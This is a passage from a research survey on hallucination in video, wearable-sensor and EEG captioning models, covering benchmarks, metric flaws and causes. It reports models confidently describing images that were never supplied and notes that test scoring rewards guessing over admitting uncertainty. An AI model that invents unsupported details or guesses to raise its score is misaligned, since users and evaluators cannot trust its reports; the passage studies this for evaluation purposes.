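When a video has sound, a model may also describe something as visible when it can only be heard, such as a barking dog. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 2,136 videos and 5,302 yes-or-no questions. Some questions ask whether something audible is also visible, others whether something visible is making a sound, and a third group whether the sound and picture belong together. To get more mismatches, the researchers swapped the soundtracks of about half the videos.

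Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model can get 50% by always giving the same answer. Video-LLaMA nearly did this, answering yes to at least 99.9% of the questions in each group and getting about 50% right. PandaGPT, the best of the six models on the first two groups, got 58.5% and 61.3%. On questions about what was visible, five of the six models did better when the researchers removed the sound, which suggests that the sound had misled them. All six models are now several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

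Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *EGOILLUSION*, cover video from cameras that people wear. They wrote 8,000 questions about 1,400 recordings, most between 30 seconds and five minutes long, and used three methods to provoke errors:

- Half the questions replace the object someone handled with another object in the scene. If the person cut a banana and an orange lay nearby, the question asks whether the person cut the orange.
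- A quarter change the order of events, for example by asking whether a dog barked after someone cut a rope when it barked before.
- A quarter assume something false. "Why did the person leave their hat?" has no correct direct answer if there was no hat, so the model has to reject the premise.

The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 59.4% right, compared with 86.1% for people. GPT-4o got 58.8%, and LLaVA-OneVision got 58.1% with both 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions from Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM were usually "yes". Swapping objects is useful because it separates recognizing what is in a scene from recognizing what someone did with it. A model that detects an orange and a cutting action, but not which fruit the person cut, will fail.

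### Correct answers without the video

A model can sometimes answer correctly without using the video. Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text of randomly chosen VideoHallucer questions without the videos, and it got 32.5% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing. In one subcategory it got 61.3%. The wording must therefore reveal some of the answers, perhaps because the false version of a question often describes something less plausible. EVA scored 39.1% on the full test, not far above GPT-4o's 32.5% without video.

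Asking the same question about two different videos avoids this problem. In one part of *VidHalluc* (2024), which is separate from VidHal, the question names an action that occurs in only one of the videos, so the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that relies only on the text will get one of the two wrong unless it answers the same question inconsistently.

If the two videos look very different, a model might answer correctly from the setting alone, such as by saying yes to "Is someone swimming?" because there is a pool. In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos with nearly the same background but a different action, object or order of events. In one pair, a woman chooses a dress in one video and folds it in the other. Their main score for yes-or-no questions gives credit only when a model answers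 every question in a related group correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, with 49.2%, compared with 74.3% for people. GPT-4o scored 27.0%. The human score suggests that some questions are hard or ambiguous even for careful viewers.

Gong and colleagues looked for lucky answers differently, using an automatic tool to check the claims in three systems' answers against frames from long videos. They found that 42% to 65% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support. These figures are uncertain because, on a second set of videos, the tool reported hallucinations in nearly every answer, even when the researchers had supplied the right part of the video and accuracy had risen by about 17 percentage points. The researchers think the tool sampled too few frames to confirm all the claims in long answers. It still matters whether a correct answer was guessed or observed, because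 a question-based test gives both the same credit.

### Verifying a detail and describing it

A model may answer a question about a detail correctly but get the same detail wrong in a description. In one ARGUS video, LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that there was one chameleon, then wrote a caption describing two. The question directed the model to the number of animals, but the caption was open-ended, so nothing prompted the model to check the number.

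Rawal and colleagues tested how closely a model's ability to describe a video without inventing details is related to its ability to check statements about that video. For 50 videos, they turned each sentence of a model's caption into a true-or-false question and had the same model answer it with the video as input. The model's captions tended to have a lower hallucination cost for videos where its answers were more accurate, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.48).

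Even this moderate correlation may overstate the connection. If the model answered "true" every time, its accuracy for each video would equal the share of its sentences about that video that were supported. Videos with more hallucinations would then have lower accuracy, producing a strong negative correlation even though the model hadn't verified anything.

Longer descriptions add to the gap between the two kinds of test because they contain more details to get wrong. A model with 95% accuracy on single questions can still make errors in a large share of its descriptions. If it gets each detail right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a description with 20 details has only a 36% chance of having no errors (0.95²⁰). When errors cluster, as they did in CaptionBench, more descriptions will have no errors and the rest will have several each.

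Question-based tests also cover only the errors that someone thought to ask about. VideoHallucer has about two questions per video, whereas ARGUS checks about 19 sentences. For the wall-wiping clip, which shows one person, a question writer could easily have asked how many people appear, but would have had no reason to ask about the actions that Gemini 3.1 Pro described for the invented second person.

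## What do models invent when the input comes from a wearable sensor?

Wearable sensors record much less than a camera, so their readings often can't show whether a claim is true. Anyone with the wall-wiping footage can count the people in it, but a model describing someone's day from sensor readings can make many unsupported claims without contradicting the data.

### What each signal can establish

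The Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices in the SensorLM study by Zhang and colleagues had five kinds of sensor. The table lists a claim that each could support and some questions it leaves open.

| Sensor | What it tracks | A claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical pulse sensor | Heart rate and the time between beats | Heart rate rose from 65 to 90 | Whether the cause was exercise, heat, caffeine, fever or an argument |
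| Accelerometer | Steps, and the strength and rhythm of movement | The person walked for ten minutes | Where they went, why, and what they carried |
| Skin temperature sensor | Temperature and how fast it changes | The wrist cooled by one degree | Whether the room was cold or a blanket had slipped off |
| Skin conductance sensor | How easily the skin carries a current, which rises with sweat | Sweating increased | Whether heat, effort or emotion caused it |
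| Altimeter | Changes in air pressure | The person probably went up or down | Whether they took the stairs, a lift or a hill path |

The researchers also had to condense the readings, because storing them in full would have taken too much space and battery power. The accelerometer takes 25 readings a second on each of three axes, or 4,500 a minute, and the researchers reduced each minute to ten figures, such as the number of steps. Lifting a cup takes about a second and changes those figures slightly, but scratching an ear does too, so a slight change could come from either movement.

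Like the blue cup and the red one, two events can produce the same readings, which then can't help anyone choose between them. For events A and B and a recording x, the rule for updating probabilities is

p(A | x) / p(B | x) = [p(x | A) / p(x | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B given the recording. The middle factor measures how much better the recording fits A than B, and the last factor is the odds before anyone looks at the recording.

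Suppose someone's heart rate climbs by 30 beats a minute while their wrist stays almost still. They could be on an exercise bike with both hands on the bars, or watching a tense football match. If these readings are equally likely in both cases, they don't change the odds. For someone who cycles four times as often as they watch football, the odds are four to one in favor of cycling both before and after the recording. A model that always wrote "cycling" would be right 80% of the time without using the sensor data.

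Descriptions of sensor data also differ in how much interpretation they add. *ActivityNarrated* (Ray, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives "reaching forward," "picking up a cup" and "preparing coffee" as descriptions that could all fit the same data. All three may be true, but the data doesn't support them equally. A wrist sensor can record the reach, while "picking up a cup" adds an object and "preparing coffee" adds a purpose and a drink.

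### Three levels of caption

SensorLM's training data covers 2,489,570 days of recordings from people in 127 countries, all from March and April 2024. Each day is a grid of 26 features by 1,440 minutes. Almost none of this data came with a description, so Zhang and colleagues generated captions automatically at three levels.

TimeCap later used the same three types of caption. A statistical caption might give a mean heart rate of 88.7, a structural one might describe a falling heart rate between minutes 680 and 960, and a semantic one might read "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561". SensorLM's semantic captions also include moods that people logged, such as "Frustrated".

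Anyone with the readings can check a statistical or structural caption. Checking a semantic caption requires the activity record or the mood log, because no sensor on the watch measures frustration. Yet SensorLM learned to recognize activities from the semantic captions. The researchers tested this by having the model match recordings with the names of 20 activities without further training. Its AUC was 0.51 after training on statistical captions alone and 0.50 after structural captions alone, both about chance level. The AUC was 0.71 with semantic captions and 0.84 with semantic and structural captions together.

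An AUC of 0.84 still allows many mistakes. When SensorLM had to choose one of the 20 activities, its average accuracy per activity was 31%, compared with 5% for guessing. Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two general-purpose models from Google, got 5% and 7%.

### High scores for captions about the wrong activity

The researchers scored captions from the same three models on 200 recordings, using semantic captions as references. In a separate test, each model had to pick a recording's caption from a set of 100.

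| Model | BERTScore F1 | METEOR | ROUGE | Right caption picked from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 5% |
| SensorLM | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 100% |

Gemma's BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, was only 0.09 below SensorLM's. But Gemma picked the right caption 1% of the time and had it among its ten best choices 10% of the time, the same rates as guessing.

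Writing a caption and choosing one are different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. A model might describe a recording reasonably well but do poorly when comparing it with 100 candidate captions in one long prompt. SensorLM's perfect result also doesn't mean that the captions it writes are accurate. A caption that lists the times of several events is nearly unique to that day, so a model could match it by timing without identifying the activities. Zhang and colleagues note that SensorLM gave high similarity scores to captions with a similar activity at the same time, such as "Walk" instead of "Run".

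Gemma and Gemini could also have earned a high BERTScore without understanding the readings. Their prompt included four example captions written from the same templates as the references, so a model could copy the phrasing and guess the rest. It would have had to guess many of the event times, because each row of its input was an average over ten minutes. One example caption reports a bike ride from minute 912 to 917, and those times can't be determined from ten-minute averages.

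One sentence in that prompt was "An instance of Walk was identified from minute 279 to 289." Suppose this is the reference and a model writes, "An instance of Run was identified from minute 640 to 655." Eight of the 11 words match in the same order, so the ROUGE-L score is 8/11, or 0.73, even though the activity, start time and end time are all wrong.

Another model might use a different template and write, "A Walk period between minutes 279 and 289." All three facts are right, but only "Walk", "279" and "289" match the reference. The precision is 3/8 and the recall is 3/11, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.32, less than half that of the false caption. The BLEU-4 score is 0.35 for the false caption and 0 for the true one, because the true caption shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

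The problem is worse here than in video captions because only a few words in each sentence state facts and the template supplies the rest. A program could easily score the facts separately by extracting the activity and the two times from each sentence. A caption that got the activity right but missed the start time by two minutes could then score higher than one that got everything wrong.

### Recovering an activity and recovering its details

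Several systems can name an activity from motion data fairly well, but tests of finer details are much rarer. In Sensor2Text, Chen and colleagues used two sets of recordings. In one, made in a kitchen, people wore a body-tracking suit, muscle sensors on the arms and an eye tracker. In the other, people had only a smartphone and a smartwatch. Each phone or watch sensor supplied four values per reading, compared with 66 for the suit.

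The scores in both cases came from comparing captions with activity labels that the researchers had rewritten as sentences, such as "A person is slicing a cucumber." A model therefore gets a perfect score if it picks the right label and repeats the label's usual wording. Sensor2Text had a CIDEr score of 62.2 out of 100 in the kitchen and 33.3 with the phone and watch. The activities also differed between the two sets, so the drop can't be attributed to the sensors alone. The kitchen recordings allow a cleaner comparison of the sensors, with CIDEr scores of 17.4 for eye tracking alone, 45.3 for muscle activity alone and 53.4 for body tracking alone.

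These scores don't measure invented details, because the references contain almost no details. The evidence on details comes from a few published conversations, including those about the item on the floor and the person "in a hurry". Chen and colleagues conclude that simpler sensors mainly reduce the model's grasp of details, and that it can still recognize activities. The examples fit that conclusion, but nobody counted how often details were wrong.

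Some details can be inferred from body movement. In a kitchen recording too dark for three video models to interpret, Sensor2Text correctly described someone taking items from a cabinet and correctly answered that the cabinet was above the person. The suit tracks the position of the arm, which changes when someone reaches up.

Other answers are harder to defend. When asked whether the person slicing a cucumber was good at cooking, Sensor2Text replied that they seemed "very skilled" and were working with "precision and care". The researchers present this as a successful answer, but they had no independent rating of the person's skill. GPT-4, which had a frame from the video, gave a more faithful reply, saying that one action wasn't enough to judge.

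Ray and colleagues tested a freer kind of description. They recorded 22 people who wore up to 15 motion sensors and followed no shared script. The reference descriptions came from the participants' narration and expert annotators. Their model, ActNarrator, has to find where each activity starts and ends before describing it.

For people who weren't in its training data, ActNarrator ranked a matching description first 36.2% of the time, out of an average of 151 candidates, and 29.8% of the time with only a right-wrist sensor. When the researchers reduced its captions to 23 broad classes of movement, such as bending, accuracy was 80.9% with all the sensors and 59.3% with the wrist sensor. Broad classes are much easier to get right than full descriptions, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

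ActNarrator's captions had an average BERTScore of 0.734, but this covers only the activities it located well enough. At the researchers' threshold, it located 66.4% of the annotated activities, so the average leaves out about a third of them. Ray and colleagues also warn that a caption can resemble the reference while missing an important object or goal.

To test whether ActNarrator's captions were good enough to answer questions about an hour of activity, researchers gave its timeline to a language model, which had to answer "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient. The model correctly answered 88.3% of questions about times and 69.5% of questions about content, such as "Did the participant interact with food?" With human-written captions, the score on content questions was only slightly higher, at 74.4%.

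That is encouraging, but the setting probably helped. Everyone was in one room with designated places for particular activities, so a model could learn that certain movements usually went with food. The same movements in an office or a workshop might involve something other than food.

AnyMo's accuracy figures don't measure invented details, because its test scored only the activity's name. IMU4D is one of the few systems scored on objects, and it got most of them wrong on one dataset.

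### Explaining an unusual day

People who wear a tracker often want to know why they slept badly or moved less than usual, which is harder to establish than what they did. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, tested how language models answer such questions. They call the main fault epistemic overreach, meaning that an explanation implies more than the sensor evidence can justify, even if it happens to be true.

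The audit used three collections of phone and wearable data from American college students. It included data from 45 students in StudentLife, which covers one term at Dartmouth College; 150 in CollegeExperience, which covers several years there; and 237 in GLOBEM, which covers four groups of students at the University of Washington.

For each student, a program looked for days when activity, sleep or self-reported mood was unusually low. It calculated

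z = (the day's value − the student's recent average) / (the student's standard deviation)

and selected days with z of −1 or less. This threshold isn't strict. If a student's days followed a bell curve, about 16% of them would qualify, or roughly one a week. Many of these "anomalous" days may have had no particular cause.

The researchers chose 829 such days and gave each model data for the day itself and the two days before it. They varied the amount of evidence across three levels:

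- E1 contained activity, sleep and mood, where available.
- E2 added signs of interaction, such as phone use and conversations or nearby Bluetooth devices.
- E3 added wider context. For StudentLife, this was the student's own calendar, classes and deadlines. For the other two, it was location and the university's academic calendar.

They also used two prompts to ask the model what may have contributed to the unusual day. The "open" prompt included a gentle reminder to separate observations from interpretations. The "bounded" prompt added firm rules requiring the model to use only the evidence provided, avoid causes it couldn't trace to that evidence, acknowledge missing data and hedge when evidence was weak.

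Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano each wrote explanations for 829 days, at three evidence levels and with two prompts, for a total of 14,922 explanations. All three models are small, so their scores aren't estimates of how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

### The 16 questions

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each explanation with the evidence behind it and answered 16 yes-or-no questions. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 0 means no overreach. The table summarizes the questions and gives each group's range of average scores across the three datasets under the open prompt.

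| Type of overreach | What the judge looked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unsupported cause; two things that merely occurred together treated as cause and effect; a mechanism that the data can't show | 0.30–0.39 |
| Confidence | Speculation presented as likely or established; too little hedging; a broad conclusion from a few days | 0.23–0.26 |
| Diagnosis | An unsupported health condition; an unsupported state of mind; an ordinary day made to sound like a serious problem | 0.17–0.22 |
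| Missing context | Relevant gaps ignored; missing data taken to mean that nothing happened; circumstances assumed | 0.02–0.04 |
| Timing | Events in the wrong order; evidence moved to another time; a later event affecting an earlier one; a cause that doesn't fit the timeline | About 0 |

Models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. In one StudentLife case, a student's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano correctly reported the low mood but then offered explanations the data didn't support. It scored 0.438, or seven of the 16 items.

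In another case, a GLOBEM student's data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day, yet the program had selected it as a day of poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the value as anomalous and then suggested possible causes in the student's life, although a processing error is a much better explanation for more than 24 hours of sleep in a day.

Under the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience, or a little over two "yes" answers per explanation. These scores can't be read as the percentage of claims that were unsupported, because a single sentence that blames a quiet day on stress could count as an unsupported cause, an overconfident statement and an unsupported state of mind. The scores can also understate the problem. The timing questions hardly ever applied, so an explanation that failed all the others would score only 0.75.

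Both prompts asked for possible causes, although the data could rarely establish one. The audit therefore measures how models respond when asked for an explanation. A model asked only to describe the day might add far fewer causes.

### More evidence and stricter instructions

Extra evidence did not reliably reduce overreach. Under the open prompt, StudentLife scores stayed almost the same across the three levels, at 0.170, 0.167 and 0.168. GLOBEM scores fell from 0.164 to 0.125, and CollegeExperience scores from 0.165 to 0.102.

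Zhu and colleagues suggest that StudentLife scored highest because details such as deadlines give a model material for a plausible story. But the three datasets had nearly equal scores at E1, which doesn't include deadlines. The gap opened because extra evidence lowered the other two datasets' scores and left StudentLife's unchanged.

Most of that improvement came from one model. Llama's GLOBEM score fell from 0.123 at E1 to 0.016 at E3, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. The researchers interpret Llama's low scores as caution. A very small model given a long input may also have repeated numbers instead of explaining them. The score would be low either way, because it doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful.

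The bounded prompt had a clearer effect, reducing the average score by 42% for StudentLife, 40% for GLOBEM and 37% for CollegeExperience. The table lists the scores under the open prompt, then those under the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
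| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

GPT-5-nano's scores went from the worst of the three models to well below Qwen's, which barely changed in CollegeExperience. In a few cases the stricter prompt raised scores instead of lowering them. Llama's GLOBEM score at E2 rose 64%, from 0.023 to 0.038, but this is only about a quarter of one item per explanation.

One student had an activity score close to zero on a day with 13.86 hours of sleep. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the reason for the low activity couldn't be determined conclusively, but it suggested interpretations anyway and scored 0.312. For a similar day with 11.65 hours of sleep, GPT-5-nano only described the readings and compared them with the previous days, and it scored 0.

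The bounded prompt may even have encouraged some of the remaining overreach, because it recommended phrases such as "may suggest". Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still introduces the idea of stress when the data contain no sign of it.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the rubric, two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their scores had a correlation of 0.817. They agreed on 86.3% of the individual items, but much of this agreement could be due to chance because most answers were "no". Two people who each answered "yes" to a random 15% of the items would agree on about 75% of them.

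This check measures agreement between two people. It shows that people can apply the rubric fairly consistently, but not that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied it correctly, because the study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with either person.

The two researchers' scores also differed by an average of 0.091, while the bounded prompt lowered the average scores by only 0.05 to 0.07. Random disagreements of that size largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in the judge would not. The judge's input named the prompt behind each explanation, so the judge could have scored those from the bounded prompt more leniently.

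The broad pattern is still believable, though the exact percentages are less certain. The drop for GPT-5-nano was large in all three datasets, and in the published cases models make a correct observation and then give an unsupported cause for it.

### Explanations tied to the signal

By contrast, *Peak-Detector* (2026) found no factual errors in explanations tied to peaks extracted from the signal. A peak is part of the recording, so a checker can see whether it occurs where the explanation places it. A checker can also compare the recording with the statistics and trends in CaTS-Bench captions and the heart-rate spikes that TimeCap describes.

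Suppose a model reports that a wearer's heart rate peaked at 118 at ten past three, and adds "because of a stressful phone call". The heart rate data can confirm the peak, but not that there was a call or that it was stressful. A phone log could confirm the call, but someone would have to ask the wearer whether it was stressful.

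## Why do models state details that the input does not show?

A heart rate recording contains nothing about phone calls, so a model that attributes a peak to a stressful call must get that detail from somewhere else, usually from patterns in its training text. Whether the recording can override those patterns depends on what the training captions contained, how much of the recording reaches the language model, and how the model uses it. Scoring also matters, because developers train and choose models that score well. Few experiments isolate any one of these causes.

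### What the model expects before it receives the recording

Developers usually build a captioning system on a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. That text gives the model its language prior. The probability of a description y given a recording x splits into the prior and the recording's contribution:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the description's average probability over all recordings the model might receive with the same instruction. The last term is positive if this recording makes the description more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

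The same split works for single words. Suppose a model has written "She picks up a", and the prior probability of the next word is 60% for "cup" and 1% for "stapler". She picks up a stapler, but the video is blurry and fits a stapler only 20 times better than a cup. The odds of "stapler" against "cup" are then 20 × 1/60, or one to three, so the model will probably write "cup". If the view were clear and fitted a stapler 1,000 times better, the odds would be about 17 to one in favour of "stapler". If the last term is near zero for both words, the odds stay at 60 to one in favour of "cup", whatever she picked up.

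That term can be near zero because the recording lacks the relevant information (an accelerometer does not record the colour of a cup) or because the model fails to use information that is there. The model's sentence looks the same in both cases, so researchers have tested the prior by removing the input.

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories in fields including medicine, geography and art. The researchers counted a response as a mirage only if it described the missing image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it was missing. The frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this in over 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added the kind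 of instructions that testers often put in prompts, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details included licence plate numbers and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. It reported disease far more often than a normal result, and its common answers included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. The model's prior probably reflects what people write about more than how common things are, since someone who asks about a photo of their skin is usually worried about it.

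Four models also took six standard tests without the images or video frames, and on average they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Random guessing explains part of this. One test has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally gets 75% right would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. But random guessing can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present, and answers more cautiously when told to guess.

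All the questions presupposed an image, so some mirages may come from models accepting the user's assumptions. A missing image is also an unusual input, and a model that invents one may still use a real one properly. Asadi and colleagues suggest that training lets models use the text as a shortcut, but say they haven't identified the internal mechanism.

### Recordings replaced with noise

Another test gives the model meaningless input. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and several research groups have tried to turn these recordings into the sentence a person is reading. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained such models on either real recordings or random numbers, then tested each model on both. The sentences came from film reviews and Wikipedia, and no test sentence appeared in the training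 data.

The table shows the results for a model based on BART, a language model from 2019. BLEU-1 is the version of BLEU that counts only single words, given here as a percentage. For the last column, the researchers gave the model the correct previous words at every step, as an earlier study had done.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 with correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
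| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

Supplying the correct words almost tripled the scores, because the model then only had to continue a sentence that was already right. The brain recordings did not measurably improve the scores in either column. BLEU is a poor measure of truth, but it is adequate for this comparison because a model that used the recordings should match more words with them than with noise. A model based on T5, another language model, did slightly better on EEG than on noise (16.64 against 15.42 after training on EEG), but the gap is too small to prove much.

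In one test, a person read a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. The model trained and tested on EEG generated, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The model trained and tested on noise described a man's political science degree from the University of Virginia. Both sentences were fluent and specific but unrelated to the review. When the models were not given the correct previous words, they often began with "He was", whatever the person was reading.

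### Training captions that say more than the input holds

Training on captions also changes the prior. Suppose researchers film people handling bottles while a watch records their wrist movements. Annotators write captions from the video, and the researchers train a model to produce those captions from the motion data alone. The bottle is blue in 40% of the captions, red in 30% and clear in 30%, and people move the same way whatever the colour.

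If the model gives the three colours probabilities b, r and c, its average training penalty for the colour word is

−0.4 log b − 0.3 log r − 0.3 log c

The average penalty is lowest, at 1.09 with natural logarithms, when b, r and c equal the shares of "blue", "red" and "clear" in the captions. A model that put 80% on "blue" and 10% on each of the others would average 1.47, because the penalty would be large whenever the caption said "red" or "clear". The best-fitting model therefore learns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%.

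If the model always writes the most likely word, it writes "blue" every time and is wrong 60% of the time. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it is wrong 66% of the time (1 − 0.4² − 0.3² − 0.3²). Either way, the reader sees "a blue bottle" or "a red bottle", with no sign that the model gave that colour a probability of only 40% or 30%.

Every caption in this example is true of its video, so correcting mistakes in the training data wouldn't help. Whether the model states a colour depends on how often the captions name one. If half of them had said only "a bottle", the model would have learned a probability of 50% for no colour, 20% for blue and 15% each for red and clear, and its most likely wording would have left the colour out.

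Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more general result about models that learn from error-free text:

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The quantity m is the share of statements sorted wrongly when the model's own probabilities are used to separate valid statements from random errors, in a set that is half of each. V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. Training on text tends to make δ small.

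The bound also holds for the bottle. The sorting rule accepts an answer if its probability is above 1/E, which is ½ here because each bottle has two wrong colours. No colour reaches ½, so the rule rejects them all and misclassifies every valid statement, which makes m equal to ½. V/E is also ½ and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 50%. Random picking has an error rate of 66%, which is consistent with the bound.

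Kalai and colleagues focused mainly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A birthday the model hasn't learned could still be in a book, but the colour of the bottle isn't in the motion data, so more training examples of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

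In a real counterpart to the bottle example, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions, it outscored frontier models that had the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Captions and answers can therefore teach a model to describe recordings it has never received. The experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on patterns in the text when it is trained with the images.

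Real sensor captions can go much further beyond the input than a colour, as in the long SensorCaps narrations.

### What the language model never receives

Even when the recording contains a detail, processing may remove it before it reaches the language model. If software keeps 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-second video of 300 frames, the kept frames are about 0.6 seconds apart, so an event that lasts 0.2 seconds has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between them. Sampling can also remove evidence of which way something moved.

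Compression removes detail within each frame. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 448 × 448, only about a tenth of the pixels remain, and letters that were 20 pixels tall are now about eight. The model may still detect a label on a bottle but be unable to read it. Compressed video files also lose fine texture, which can matter for questions such as whether a cloth is wet.

The encoder then reduces what is left to a limited number of vectors. Sensor2Text uses 64 of them for sixteen seconds of cooking. The EEG models start from 840 numbers for each word, which average the signal's strength in eight frequency bands while the reader looks at that word. These averages don't record when the signal rose and fell during that time. If two recordings produce the same vectors, a language model of any size can't tell them apart.

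It is often hard to tell whether processing removed a detail or the sensor never recorded it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this question for EEG in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* On the older reading data, eight models again scored about the same on real recordings and noise. The researchers then collected new data over eight days, in which people silently repeated sentences they had just read, with four or 16 repetitions of each sentence. Instead of scoring the wording, they measured how well a vector predicted from the EEG correlated with a vector for the correct sentence.

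The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 for real EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 for noise, which the researchers take as evidence that EEG contains information about language. But each of the eight models has the same published noise figure, to two decimal places, for the new data as for the old, so the researchers may have reused the old noise results instead of running the test again with the new sentences.

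They also compared the recordings directly, without a captioning model. Recordings were most alike when they came from the same person on the same day, and repeating the same sentence made them only slightly more alike. So the signal seems to contain little information about the sentence, which limits what better processing could recover.

The similar acceptance rates of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.2 in CaptionBench suggest that more input doesn't guarantee more accurate video captions. Missing information explains why a model can't name the right colour for a bottle, but not why it names a colour at all instead of writing "a bottle".

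### Does the model stop looking?

When a language model produces a token, each layer assigns weights, called attention, to the earlier tokens and the vectors from the recording. These weights add up to one and control how much information the layer takes from each position. A popular explanation for hallucinated details is that the recording gets too little attention.

Longer text could make this worse. Suppose a model spread its attention evenly over 64 sensor vectors and all the text so far. With 36 text tokens, the sensor vectors would get 64% of the attention (64 out of 100). With 336, they would get 16% (64 out of 400). An image of 576 vectors would still get 63% with 336 text tokens, so the effect would be larger for sensor models. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so this arithmetic shows only that attention to the sensor data could fade as the text grows. The evidence from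 CaptionBench is indirect. Longer overviews were only slightly more likely to be rejected, which doesn't suggest a strong effect, but all the overviews were short.

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, tested the claim that models hallucinate when they pay little attention to the image. They showed LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, a picture of a cricketer and asked whether the bat was under the batter's body. It wasn't, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. For each layer, they estimated which answer it favoured and added up its attention to the image. "Yes" overtook "no" in the middle layers, while attention to the image was still high. Attention then reached its maximum at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

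The researchers also collected a larger set of questions that the model had answered wrongly. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of these cases. The layer where attention differed least sharply between neighbouring parts of the image favoured it in 43%. The researchers interpret this as the model briefly recovering the right answer before later layers override it.

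Both figures are less striking than they look, because the set contains only wrong answers. Any layer that usually agrees with the final answer will score close to zero on it. The benchmark's questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would be right about half the time, which is more than 43%. The cricket example still shows that a model can give a lot of attention to an image and get it wrong, so low attention cannot be the only cause.

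Many errors in video captions fit that finding. In the wall-wiping clip, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the objects right, so it clearly used the video, but it mixed up whose hands were whose. Attention weights show where a layer takes information from, but not whether that information is right or how the model uses it.

The study by Cao and colleagues used images and one-word answers, so it can't show whether attention to a video or sensor recording fades over a description of several hundred words.

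### When a guess scores better than silence

In the bottle example, a model could also write that it cannot tell the colour. Suppose a test gives one point for the right colour and nothing for a wrong colour or "cannot tell". Always answering "blue" earns an average of 0.4 points, and "cannot tell" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues show that on any question with right-or-wrong scoring, a guess has a higher expected score than "cannot tell" if it has any chance of being right, because its expected score is the probability that it is correct. If a wrong answer lost a point, "blue" would average −0.2 and "cannot tell" would score higher.

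Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used language model tests they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same incentive to guess in four other popular tests. This incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a model with no relevant knowledge gains by guessing.

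Caption scores are less consistent. Suppose each reference caption reads "a man shakes a blue bottle", "a man shakes a red bottle" or "a man shakes a clear bottle", with the colours in their usual proportions. A model can either always write "blue" or leave the colour out.

| Caption | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
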